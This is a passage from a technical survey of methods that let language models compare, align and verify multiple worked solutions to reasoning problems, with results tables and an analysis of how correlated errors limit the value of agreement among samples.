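2. It rewrites each solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, looks for errors, and judges whether the final answer is correct. It does this 50 times per solution, and the average verdict is the solution's score.
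3. If the three best solutions score within 5 percentage points of one another but disagree on the answer, the model compares them in pairs, 100 times for each pair. The solution that wins the most comparisons is the final choice. Otherwise, the solution with the highest score is.

On most of the problem sets, the model first scored each solution only 10 times and dropped the weakest ones to save computation.

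Each comparison uses five prompts in sequence. The model reads the first solution sentence by sentence, then the second. It lists the disagreements and traces each one to where the solutions first diverge. It then examines why the solutions reach different answers. It waits until the last prompt to make the best case for each side and decide which is right.

The fourth prompt covers solutions that use different methods. It says their steps may not line up, but the solutions may still make "contradicting subclaims", which the model can investigate.

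In the divisibility example, this makes reference C more useful. Reference C never counts the multiples of 6, but it fits 16 full blocks of six into the first 100 numbers. Each block contains exactly one multiple of 6, and the four numbers left over contain none. This implies that there are 16 multiples of 6, which contradicts the candidate's 17. Reference B can help in a similar way. If the total is 67 and the counts of 50 and 33 are right, the overlap must be 16. In both cases, the critic has to derive the contradiction itself and could make a mistake.

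Zhao and colleagues also ran their system without the comparisons. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| Problem set | Majority vote | Scores only | Scores and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 75 | 94 | 97 |
| AIME 2024, second exam (15) | 4 | 7 | 8 |

On MATH, the system did slightly worse than a majority vote until it compared solutions. The three best solutions to each problem had an average score of nearly 90 percent, so the scores did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. On the logic puzzles in LiveBench Reasoning, though, most of the improvement over voting came from the scores. Each result comes from a single run, and the gain on the AIME is one problem.

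The comparisons, up to 300 per problem, also used extra computation. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether using the same amount of computation for more scoring would have helped as much. Their test counts correct final answers, so it doesn't measure how often the model located the first error, even though they prompted it to find where the solutions diverge.

The scores and costs are now dated. Zhao and colleagues estimated that the full procedure would cost about $650 per question, or $200 if the model first discarded weak solutions. Using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to check the solutions brought this down to $12. By 2026, the open model gpt-oss-120b solved AIME 2024 problems in about 74 percent of single attempts, without this procedure.

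### Reading all the solutions at once

Comparing every pair of solutions soon takes a lot of computation, since eight solutions form 28 pairs and 25 form 300. A model can instead read the whole set in one call, but *Mid-Harness* (2026), a study of agents that work in a computer terminal, notes that choosing among the options can become harder as the set grows, because the model has to distinguish and rank them all in a single response.

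Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling of Divergent-Convergent Reasoning*, give the model instructions on how to divide its attention. In the divergent phase, a model writes 25 solutions independently. In the convergent phase, a reviewer, which may be the same model, reads them together and writes a new solution. The reviewer's prompt tells it to:

- mark any step that appears in all the solutions as a "consensus step", which is probably correct and needs only a brief check;
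- find the steps where the solutions diverge and analyze them thoroughly;
- keep the sound version of each divergent step, or work it out afresh if every version is wrong.

A reviewer given the candidate and the original reference A would quickly confirm the 50 and the 33, then spend its effort checking whether there are 16 or 17 multiples of 6. A critic could do the same and report the first step it finds wrong in the candidate.

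These instructions treat a step shared by all the solutions as probably correct. If reference A also rounds up, 17 becomes a consensus step. The comparison then makes the error harder to catch, because the prompt describes consensus steps as needing little attention. Whether shared steps deserve this trust depends on how often solutions make the same mistake.

The paper's description of the method refers to steps common to "most" solutions, which is looser than the prompt's "all". Suppose 24 of 25 solutions round up to 17 and one gives 16. Under the prompt's wording, the step is divergent and the reviewer should study it, but the looser rule means the reviewer could treat 17 as settled.

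#### Results

Wen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if more than half of a model's answers to it were correct. With gpt-oss-120b, a round of review raised the number solved from 23 to 27 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, and from 24 to 27 in AIME 2025. On the easier MATH problems, the share solved rose only from 85.0 to 85.8 percent. Llama 4 Maverick, a weaker model, gained far more on MATH, where the share of its individual answers that were correct rose from 36 to 74 percent.

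Adding solutions from other models had mixed effects. On AIME 2024, the small model Granite 4 was right in 7.5 percent of its reviews when it read only its own solutions, and in 67.5 percent when it read solutions from four models. Much of this gain could have come from adopting a stronger model's answer. The strongest of the four, gpt-oss-120b, fell from 88.1 to 84.0 percent. Wen and colleagues suggest that the weaker models' mistakes misled it.

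A second version uses eight reviews by gpt-oss-120b as the input for another round and repeats this until all eight agree or the budget runs out. Compared with a single round, this raised accuracy from 88.1 to 93.3 percent on AIME 2024 and from 87.2 to 92.0 percent on AIME 2025. It also used about 36 calls per problem instead of 50, because it stopped early on easy problems.

One AIME problem shows how a solution with a wrong answer can supply a correct step. The problem asks for the number of ways to place white and black chips on a 5-by-5 grid, with at most one chip per cell. All the chips in any row or column must have the same color, and adding a chip to any empty cell must break that rule. Four reviewers answered 1024, 13,806, 1024 and 122 in the first round. The correct answer is 902.

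The two solutions that reached 1024 let each row and column be white or black independently, which gives 2¹⁰ arrangements. This overcounts, because if every row is white, a black column stays empty and a white chip could still be added there. In the second round, two reviewers noticed this and corrected the count to 902. In the third, all four agreed on 902.

At least one of the original solutions had probably reached 902, although Wen and colleagues present this case as a recovery from a set of solutions that were all wrong. One first-round reviewer listed 902 among the proposed answers it rejected. The solution that ended in 13,806 had also stated the missing condition, that the colors among the rows must match those among the columns, and had calculated 902 as an intermediate result.

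Wen and colleagues did not test the same prompt without the instruction to check shared steps only briefly, so it is unclear how much that instruction contributes. The single-round system also makes twice as many calls as the sampling it improves on. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less effective when a model is consistently wrong. Review helped most when a model's answers varied moderately, less when they were widely scattered, and little when they were nearly identical.

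### Choosing which solutions to compare

In *ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026), comparing solutions is one of three actions available to the orchestrator, a model that directs the work but doesn't solve the problem itself. The orchestrator can ask for a new solution by a particular method, have another call to the same model compare two to five existing solutions and write a better one, or propose a solution as final. When it proposes a final solution, a verifier that sees only the problem and the answer tries to refute it.

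A summarizer shortens each solution to numbered steps with their intermediate results and marks unsupported claims. This makes the solutions easier to compare, but the summarizer may merge routine calculations into later steps. If it reduced the last two steps of the divisibility candidate to "50 + 33 − 17 = 66", it would hide the rounding, and the step number would no longer match the original.

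The prompts give agreement less weight than Wen and colleagues' prompt does. The comparing model should recompute the decisive steps without trusting any solution or considering how many share an answer. The orchestrator should treat agreement as evidence only if the solutions reached it independently, because early agreement is usually "the same obvious route taken twice". So if the candidate and reference A both round up to 17, the orchestrator should request a solution that uses another method, such as reference B's.

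The orchestrator compares solutions mainly to choose between different answers, and its prompt recommends including one solution for each answer. This works well for finding the right answer but less well for checking an argument. If a flawed solution and a sound one both give the answer 67, the orchestrator may never compare them.

Meng and Zhang tested the system on 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with three models and three runs each. Comparisons produced between 49 and 77 percent of the final answers, depending on the model. Yet removing the comparison action lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.0 percentage points, less than the typical variation between runs. Without it, the orchestrator used a similar budget for new solutions and checks instead.

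Another experiment compared a majority vote with a single call that read the same solutions and wrote its own answer. The set of solutions was fixed, so the system couldn't make up for a missing comparison by generating more. Reading the solutions together raised accuracy over the majority vote from 44.7 to 60.7 percent for Gemma 4 31B, from 49.3 to 52.7 percent for gpt-oss-120b, and from 65.3 to 69.3 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Only Gemma's gain was large compared with the variation between runs.

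## Aligning many solutions step by step

A model that reads 25 solutions in one call has to match their steps and judge them at the same time. Several systems from 2026 separate the two tasks. They break each solution into claims and, in most cases, match the claims across solutions before a model judges any of them.

### The common procedure

Most of these systems follow some or all of this procedure:

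1. Extract the claims from each solution, along with the earlier claims that each one depends on.
2. Merge claims from different solutions that have the same meaning.
3. Record which solutions support each merged claim.
4. Find the earliest claims on which the solutions conflict.
5. Check those claims against the problem.

In a grade-school problem, 30 bees leave a hive, 15 return, and then 60 more leave. All the bees still outside then come back, and the question is how many that is. One solution adds 30 + 60 and answers 90. Another computes (30 − 15) + 60 = 75. If both solutions list the 30, the 15 and the 60, those claims merge, and the first conflict is over how many bees are still outside. According to the problem, 15 of the 90 bees that left had already returned, so the first solution is wrong that 90 come back, even though its addition is correct.

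To find the first wrong step in a candidate solution, a critic also has to keep the claims in the candidate's order and record which step each one came from. It has to check the claims before the first conflict too, because the solutions may share an earlier error.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentAuditor, which focuses on finding conflicts between solutions. This Yang is not the lead author of *Beyond the First Error*. AgentAuditor arranges the solutions in a tree, adding one at a time, starting from the root. If a step's wording is close enough to a step already at that point in the tree, the two merge. Otherwise the step starts a new branch. Wherever the tree branches, an auditing model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the branch with the better evidence.

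With small Llama and Qwen models, this raised answer accuracy by about 3.2 percentage points over a majority vote. On grade-school questions where the majority was wrong but at least one solution was right, it recovered the right answer 65 percent of the time. But the auditor only chooses between branches, so it can't report an error in a step that every solution shares. A wrong choice near the root can also permanently discard the correct solution.

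A tree also depends on the order of the steps. In the problem about numbers divisible by 2 or 3, if one solution counts the multiples of 2 first and another counts the multiples of 3 first, the tree branches at the first step even though the solutions don't conflict. A graph that links each claim only to the claims it depends on avoids this, because neither count depends on the other. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early method of this kind, which merges similar steps from several solutions into one graph and estimates each merged step's probability of success.

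### Checking a local disagreement

*Beyond Answer Voting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) uses graphs to correct majority votes over three solutions. The model that wrote the solutions turns each one into a graph whose nodes are exact quotations. It matches claims about the same quantity or proposition, lists the conflicts, and writes a short question that would settle each one.

A larger model, Qwen3-30B, then checks at most three of the conflicts. It receives the problem, the question, the two claims and the steps they rely on, but not the final answers or the vote. It must answer the question from the problem alone before assessing the claims. The possible verdicts are that one claim is right and the other wrong, that both are wrong, that they are equivalent, or that the case is undecided. The last verdict also covers claims about different things, which may both be true.

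The system corrects the majority's answer only if a refuted claim supports it, and otherwise keeps that answer. To make a correction, the system removes the claim and everything derived from it, and the original model writes a new solution using the verifier's finding. On the beehive problem, the three solutions answered 90, 15 and 75, and the system broke the tie by selecting 90 because it came first. The verifier worked out that 75 bees were still outside, and the new solution gave that answer.

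The verifier can also be wrong. One logic question asked whether dried Thai chilies could be a product of a certain bakery company. The premises imply that none of the company's products are spicy, but also that the chilies would have to be spicy if they were one of them. The chilies therefore can't be a product of the company, as two of the three solutions concluded. The third answered "uncertain" because the premises didn't link the chilies to the company directly. The verifier agreed with the third, and the system replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

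Liu and colleagues tested the system on 4,868 questions in mathematics, logic and medicine.

| Model writing the solutions | Majority vote | With corrections | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 72.7% | 63 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 66.6% | 38 | 7 |

Nearly all the fixes restored an answer that one of the three solutions had already reached. The Qwen run took about 41 seconds of GPU time per question.

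The graphs may have contributed little to these gains. On a subset of 160 questions, the majority vote got 116 right, the full system 118, and a version without the graph's links 117. The verifier is also a larger model than the ones it checks, which could explain part of the improvement.

This system identifies a specific wrong claim and the sentence it came from. But its matching prompt specifies claims close to the final answer, and the system doesn't look for the earliest conflict, so it may refute a late claim that is wrong only because of an earlier error. Liu and colleagues scored final answers, so their results don't show how often the refuted claim was the first wrong step.

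### Weighting steps by their support

*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) merges 12 solutions into one graph, three from each of four small open models. A larger model extracts the steps and their premises. The system groups steps with similar wording, and the larger model then confirms which of them make the same claim.

Each merged claim c gets a weight W(c). Let α(c) be the share of the solutions that state it. For a fact taken from the problem, the weight is simply α(c). For a derived claim,

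W(c) = α(c) × (average weight of its best-supported set of premises)

Suppose 8 of the 12 solutions state a claim, deriving it from two different sets of premises with average weights of 0.5 and 0.3. The claim's weight is 8/12 × 0.5, or about 0.33. The system chooses the answer with the highest weight, which favors answers that many solutions reach through the same reasoning.

In one question about US tax law, the 12 solutions split six to six on whether the statute supported a given statement. Both sides started from the same facts, each stated by 10 to 12 solutions. The best-supported path to the wrong answer then miscalculated 28 percent of $33,217 (the correct value is $9,300.76). Only two solutions contained that step, so the path had little weight, and the system chose the right answer. The other four wrong solutions presumably went wrong elsewhere, or worded the same mistake too differently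 for the steps to be merged. A critic checking one of those four would need more than this path to find its first error.

Across seven benchmarks in law, science, medicine, logic and reasoning about stories, Reasoning Consensus answered 69.4 percent of questions correctly, compared with 69.0 percent for a majority vote over the same solutions. The method used 4.1 times as many tokens as the vote, about half of them for extracting the graphs. It helped most when the vote was tied, which happened in about 5 percent of cases. In those cases it was right 49.4 percent of the time, compared with 40.9 percent for a random choice.

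The system displays the best-supported path to each answer, and the reader has to find where the paths diverge and which is right. It doesn't name a first error because no model checks the claims against the problem. Parulekar and colleagues tested the system with 18 graduate students, who had to identify the main point behind the majority answer and the place where the solutions diverged. The students were right 82 percent of the time whether they used the graph or the 12 original solutions with a vote count, but the graph reduced the median time per question from 5.1 minutes to 3.4.

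Strong support for a step can mislead a reader, because several solutions can share the same error. In one medical question, the system gave the right answer, but six solutions included a step that named the wrong birth defect.

### Keeping the steps that recur

In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (April 2026), Ling, Liu and colleagues first tested whether a trusted final answer helps a critic find the first error. They gave four models about 600 solutions from PRMBench, with and without the correct answer. Including the answer changed the share of first errors each model located by only about one percentage point. They concluded that the answer alone wasn't enough and built CRAFT, which compares the steps of five solutions and writes a new one from what they have in common.

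CRAFT first finds the words that recur across the solutions and deletes steps that contain unusually few of them. A model then turns each solution into a graph. Each link between two steps gets a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = 0.7 × (the model's confidence in the link) + 0.3 × (the word overlap between the two steps)

CRAFT averages each link's weight over all five solutions and deletes the link if the average is below 0.3. A link found in only one solution can average at most 0.2, so CRAFT always deletes it. CRAFT also removes steps left without links. A model then writes a new solution that follows the order of the remaining graph.

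Ling and colleagues tested CRAFT with GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on two sets of logic problems and two sets of competition mathematics problems, each containing 500 problems. CRAFT beat all 12 alternative methods in seven of the eight combinations of model and problem set. On OlympiadBench, Gemini's accuracy was 73.4 percent with CRAFT and 63.8 percent with a majority vote of ten solutions. CRAFT made about 18 model calls per problem, compared with 10 for the vote.

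Comparing the solutions may account for only a small part of this gain. In a separate test with Gemini on OlympiadBench, CRAFT scored 75.6 percent with five solutions and 73.8 percent with only one, while an ordinary single solution scored 61.6 percent. Most of the improvement over an ordinary solution therefore seems to come from rewriting one as a graph and then as a new solution.

CRAFT produces a better solution. It doesn't evaluate an existing one or identify its first error. The steps it deletes can't be treated as a list of errors, because it deletes steps that are unusual, whether or not they are wrong.

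### Trying to refute the main claims

*Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) extracts claims but doesn't match them across solutions. The model ends each solution with five claims that its answer depends on. In a second call, the same model receives only the problem and those claims. It tries to refute each claim by looking for a counterexample, a miscalculation, an unjustified inference or a conflict with another claim.

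Each solution's vote is weighted by s⁵, where s is the share of its claims that are not refuted. For a solution with five claims, the weight is 1 if none are refuted, 0.8⁵ (about 0.33) if one is, and 0.6⁵ (about 0.08) if two are.

In one example, five of eight solutions gave the wrong answer, 4,193,821, and three gave the right answer, 2,851. A majority vote would choose the wrong answer, but the checks reduced its support enough for the right answer to win. For instance, if each wrong solution lost one claim and the right ones lost none, the five wrong votes would count for about 1.64 in total and the three right votes for 3.

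The next table shows answer accuracy on the 2025 CMIMC, a competition run at Carnegie Mellon University. Voting and claim checking each used 64 model calls per problem, but claim checking used half of its calls to test claims.

| Model | One solution | Majority of 64 solutions | 32 solutions with claim checks | Tokens compared with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 55.2% | 68.8% | 80.6% | 22% more |
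| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.0% | 77.5% | 82.2% | 37% fewer |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 22% fewer |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.9% | 95.0% | 97.5% | 2.5% fewer |

Xu and colleagues also looked at cases where GPT-OSS-20B's majority answer was wrong but at least one solution was right. The checks restored the right answer in 16 to 48 percent of these cases, depending on the competition and the number of solutions. The checks can't produce an answer that no solution reached.

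A refuted claim points to an error in a particular solution. But the model that wrote the solution also chose the five claims, and it may have left out the wrong step. The claims have no step numbers, and the earliest refuted claim may rest on a mistake that isn't on the list. The system also counts a claim as surviving if its verdict is missing or unreadable. Xu and colleagues use the verdicts only to weight the answers and don't measure whether the verdicts identify the first error.

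### Where alignment breaks

Matching by similarity can merge claims that contradict each other. *Attributable by Construction* (2026), a study of summarizing several documents, gives the example of "30 killed" and "47 killed", which are worded similarly. When the study's system merged claims without checking that each implied the other, the precision of its merges fell from 90 to 71 percent.

The same thing happens with worked solutions. When Parulekar and colleagues merged steps by similarity alone, accuracy fell from 69.9 to 67.5 percent, below the 68.9 percent of a majority vote. Some of the merged steps contained the same calculation with different numbers. This is especially harmful for a critic, because the differing number may be the error. In the divisibility problem, "there are 17 multiples of 6" and "there are 16 multiples of 6" could merge into one claim that both solutions seem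 to support, hiding the conflict. AgentAuditor can make this mistake because it merges steps by similarity. Even with a model confirming each merge, people agreed with only 83 percent of the merges in Reasoning Consensus.

The opposite mistake is failing to merge equivalent claims. A true claim then seems to have less support than it does, or the critic wastes a check on two phrasings of the same result. Reasoning Consensus made this mistake on logic questions where the right answer was "uncertain", because solutions justify uncertainty in many different ways. In one question, only three of the seven "uncertain" conclusions merged, while four of the five "true" ones did, and the system chose the wrong answer. CRAFT's measure of word overlap also misses paraphrases. Parulekar and colleagues found that asking a model about every plausible pair of steps took 1,247 calls per question instead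 of about 17, with no gain in accuracy.

Extracting steps from a solution can introduce errors before the matching starts. People checked a sample of the steps extracted for Reasoning Consensus and found that the original solution fully supported 64 percent, partly supported 32 percent and did not support 3 percent. The extracting model sometimes combined several sentences into one step, which makes it hard to trace an error back to the candidate. The summaries in *OPV* have the same problem. Liu and colleagues avoid it by using exact quotations, though a quotation can still be matched with the wrong claim.

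Filters that remove rare steps can also remove correct ones. Ling and colleagues describe two solutions with right answers to show what CRAFT should delete. One wrongly infers that a ship called the Leda has steam turbines from the premise that some quiet, seaworthy ships have them. The other looks for the largest two-digit number N for which N, 4N and 5N all become prime when their digits are reversed. It narrows the search in four steps, then tries the numbers from 99 down to 80 one by one without using that result. Those 19 steps are unnecessary but arithmetically correct. CRAFT would treat the false inference and the unnecessary calculations alike, because other solutions are unlikely to contain either. On mathematics problems, its graph filter deleted 45 to 70 percent of the steps that had passed the word filter.

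Weighting by support can also lead to the wrong answer when only a minority of solutions are correct. One tax-law question asked whether Alice was related to Bob as "a son or daughter of a brother or sister of the taxpayer". Eight of the 12 solutions said no, because they treated Alice as the taxpayer. The other four correctly reasoned that Alice is the daughter of Bob's brother. The graph contained the step where the two groups diverged, and four solutions supported the correct version of that step while three supported the wrong one. Reasoning Consensus still chose the wrong answer because more solutions reached it.

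Finally, solutions may share no intermediate results, which is also why Srivatsa and colleagues rewrote the reference to follow the candidate's method. In a physics question about the probability of a measurement, four solutions squared an inner product and four others divided one squared length by another. All eight got 1/3. Any two solutions shared only 18 to 26 percent of their steps on stories that the models had to interpret, compared with 35 percent on the tax-law questions.

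Using several models makes such gaps more common. Correct solutions from the same model shared 36.9 percent of their steps, and those from different models shared 28.5 percent.

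## How much agreement among solutions proves

Several systems that align solutions rely on agreement. Reasoning Consensus gives a claim more weight when more solutions contain it, and Wen and colleagues prompt the reviewer to check shared steps only briefly. These rules are safe if solutions that agree are nearly always right. That is more likely when the solutions make independent mistakes than when they all go wrong for the same reason.

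### Three references that agree

Suppose a model solves 70 percent of problems correctly, and three references from it give the same answer to a new problem. Let p be the chance that one reference is right, and let q₁, q₂ and so on be the chances that it gives each particular wrong answer. If the errors are independent, a unanimous answer from n references is right with probability

pⁿ / (pⁿ + q₁ⁿ + q₂ⁿ + …)

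If the errors spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each reference gives any particular wrong answer with probability 0.03. All three references are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and all three give the same wrong answer with probability 10 × 0.03³ = 0.00027. A unanimous answer is therefore right with probability 0.343 / 0.34327, which is more than 0.999.

Agreement is weaker evidence if the problem has one tempting mistake and every error leads to the same wrong answer. All three references then give that wrong answer with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so a unanimous answer is right with probability 0.343 / 0.370 = 0.93.

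Both results assume independent errors. Suppose instead that 10 percent of problems contain a trap, on which every sample makes the same error. On the other problems, each sample is right 77.8 percent of the time, and its errors spread over ten wrong answers as before. The model's overall accuracy is still 0.9 × 0.778 = 0.70, so the average score doesn't reveal the traps. Three samples are all correct on 0.9 × 0.778³ = 0.424 of the problems. They agree on a wrong answer for 0.100 of the problems, nearly all of which are traps. A unanimous answer is now right with probability 0.424 / 0.524 = 0.81.

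| How the errors arise | Unanimous answer right, 3 references | Unanimous answer right, 10 references |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, over ten wrong answers | 0.999 | above 0.9999 |
| Independently, all on one wrong answer | 0.93 | 0.9998 |
| From a trap on 10 percent of problems | 0.81 | 0.42 |

Ten references that agree would leave almost no doubt if their errors were independent, but when some problems are traps, a unanimous answer from ten is less likely to be right than one from three. Ten samples are all right on only 0.9 × 0.778¹⁰ = 0.073 of the problems, but they still agree on the wrong answer for the 0.1 that are traps, so the unanimous answer is right with probability 0.073 / 0.173 = 0.42. An extra sample may contain a stray mistake that breaks the agreement on an ordinary problem, but it never breaks the agreement on a trap, so the more samples the critic requires, the larger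 the share of traps among the problems that pass.

With enough samples, the most common answer is right on nearly all of the ordinary problems, so the accuracy of a majority vote approaches 90 percent. It can't go higher, because new samples make the same mistakes as the old ones on the trap problems. A system that examines solutions only when they disagree would accept those wrong answers without checking them.

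In this simple model, one sample with a different answer would prove that a problem isn't a trap. But real traps usually lead most samples, rather than all, to the same wrong answer. On the AIME problem that misled Gemini 1.5 Pro, only one of the attempts that avoided the most common wrong answer was correct.

### The effective number of votes

A common way to summarize this dependence is to ask how many independent votes a group of solutions is worth. If n solutions are equally reliable and the errors of every pair have correlation r, the effective number of votes is

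n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging n independent measurements divides the variance by n. If the measurements are correlated, the variance falls less, and the formula gives the number of independent measurements that would reduce it by the same amount. The effective number of votes equals the actual number when r is 0 and drops to 1 when r is 1. For any r above 0, it never exceeds 1/r, however many solutions there are.

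In the trap example, two samples are both wrong on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222² = 0.144 of the problems. If their errors were independent, this fraction would be 0.3² = 0.09. Dividing the difference by 0.3 × 0.7 gives an error correlation of r = 0.26. Three samples are then equivalent to 2.0 independent votes, ten are equivalent to 3.0, and no number of samples is equivalent to more than 3.9.

By this measure, ten samples are better than three, even though a unanimous answer from ten is less likely to be right. The formula describes the precision of an average, not the reliability of a unanimous answer. It also assumes all pairs of solutions are equally correlated. In addition, r usually measures only whether two solutions are wrong on the same problems, not whether they give the same wrong answer.

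The formula is also limited because it uses only correlations between pairs of solvers. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that these correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails together. The proof uses three solvers, each wrong half the time. In one case, all three are right on a quarter of the problems and exactly two are wrong on the rest. In the other, exactly one is wrong on three quarters of the problems and all three are wrong on the rest. Any two solvers are wrong together on a quarter of the problems in both cases, so r is 0 and the formula gives three full votes. Yet if the questions have only two possible answers, a unanimous answer is always right in the first case and always wrong in the second.

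#### Nine models judging the same items

For real models, the effective number can be far below the actual one. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people.

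The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. A second method that doesn't assume equal correlations gave almost the same figure. The nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9 percent of them. Kohli estimates that independent judges would have been right on about 99.98 percent. The panel as a whole did no better than its best member.

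People's errors were less alike. By the same formula, ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset.

### How often wrong answers match

The most dangerous case for a critic is two solutions that are wrong in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens among 349 models on a public leaderboard of 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13 percent of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, the figures were 60 and 33 percent.

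Models from the same company matched more often, as did models with the same base architecture. Each factor added about 7 percentage points to the match rate on the first leaderboard. The errors of accurate models were also more similar than those of inaccurate ones, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

Models can easily match more often than random choice would predict, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong options tempting. The match rates may therefore reflect the options as well as similarities between the models. Whatever causes the agreement, a critic gets less evidence from it.

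Comparisons between accurate models need some care, because two good models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each 80 percent accurate on questions with four options would agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 65 percent of the questions if they were independent and chose among the wrong options at random. If they agree on 80 percent, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

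Goel and colleagues measured how similar the mistakes of 130 models were, comparing each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

#### Problems with open answers

A worked solution usually ends in a number or an expression, which can be wrong in far more ways than a choice among four options. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers from the same model match. If five of eight samples are wrong, and three of these answer 12 while the others answer 15 and 20, the chance that two wrong answers picked at random match is (3 × 2) / (5 × 4) = 0.3. Althoubi averaged this figure over all problems with at least two wrong samples. The two models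 tested, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, so the test could vary the reasoning without changing the model.

| Chance that two wrong answers match | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on / off | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on / off |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 0.51 / 0.38 | 0.49 / 0.30 |
| AIME | 0.26 / 0.14 | 0.19 / 0.10 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions with four options) | 0.77 / 0.65 | 0.74 / 0.61 |

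The probability that two wrong solutions agree would be 0.10 if errors were spread evenly over ten wrong answers, and 1 if every error led to the same answer. The real figures lie between these extremes. The probability would be 0.5 if errors were divided evenly between two wrong answers. In that case, if three references were each right 70 percent of the time and otherwise independent, a unanimous answer would be right with probability 0.98.

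Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons that Althoubi ran. It also made them less common, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37 to 14 percent. A reasoning model therefore gives a critic fewer wrong references, but the wrong ones are more likely to agree with each other.

Sometimes every sample contains the same error. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models science and trivia questions, then sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. As the models got larger, errors that varied from sample to sample became much rarer, but errors that appeared in every sample did not, and in some cases became slightly more common. These shared errors are the closest real counterpart to the traps in the example.

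#### Errors shared across providers

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that when at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on an answer to a hard question from GPQA, the answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model that doesn't reason at length, so this figure shouldn't be applied to current models.

Ding then compared its answers with those of three Claude models on 46 of the questions.

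| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Rate expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 27% |

The expected rate accounts for how often each model chose each option letter. Matches were significantly more common than chance for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. Both providers' models were usually confident in the wrong answers they shared. This is evidence that models from different providers can confidently give the same wrong answer, but each comparison used 12 to 15 questions, so the true rate could be quite different.

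When Ding changed the order of the options, GPT-4.1-mini kept the same majority answer for only 35 percent of the questions. Part of the agreement on a multiple-choice test therefore comes from a preference for options in certain positions rather than from the science. This preference wouldn't affect worked solutions.

#### Errors shared with the critic

The critic may also make the same error that appears in the solutions. Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the key. Wrong answers counted as correct whenever both models made the same mistake, so this method overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the one supplying the key, especially those from the same company.

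Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when models judged free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51 percent. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for accuracy. A critic that resembles the model that wrote the reference solutions is therefore likely to accept some of the errors those solutions share, even if it reads every step.

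### When the problem causes the error

It may seem odd that separate samples from one model can be so dependent, since no sample influences another. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, resolve this with Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models and split each answer's error into three parts:

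error = the model's overall bias + its average error on this question + the rest

They measured errors in powers of ten. Suppose the true value is 100,000 and a model's answers cluster around 1,000. Each answer is then about two powers of ten too low, and so is the average of thirty such answers.

The model's average error on a question accounted for 91 percent of the variance in its errors, and every sample shared it. The samples were independent in the sense that their remaining errors, after subtracting that average, were almost completely uncorrelated. With a correlation of r = 0.906 between the errors of two samples, thirty samples are equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.1 independent votes. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7 percent. If the samples had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74 percent.

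Discussion didn't help either. After two rounds in which the models saw each other's answers and revised their own, the answers were much closer together, but the average error on each question had barely changed. Agreement reached this way is even weaker evidence of correctness than agreement among independent samples.

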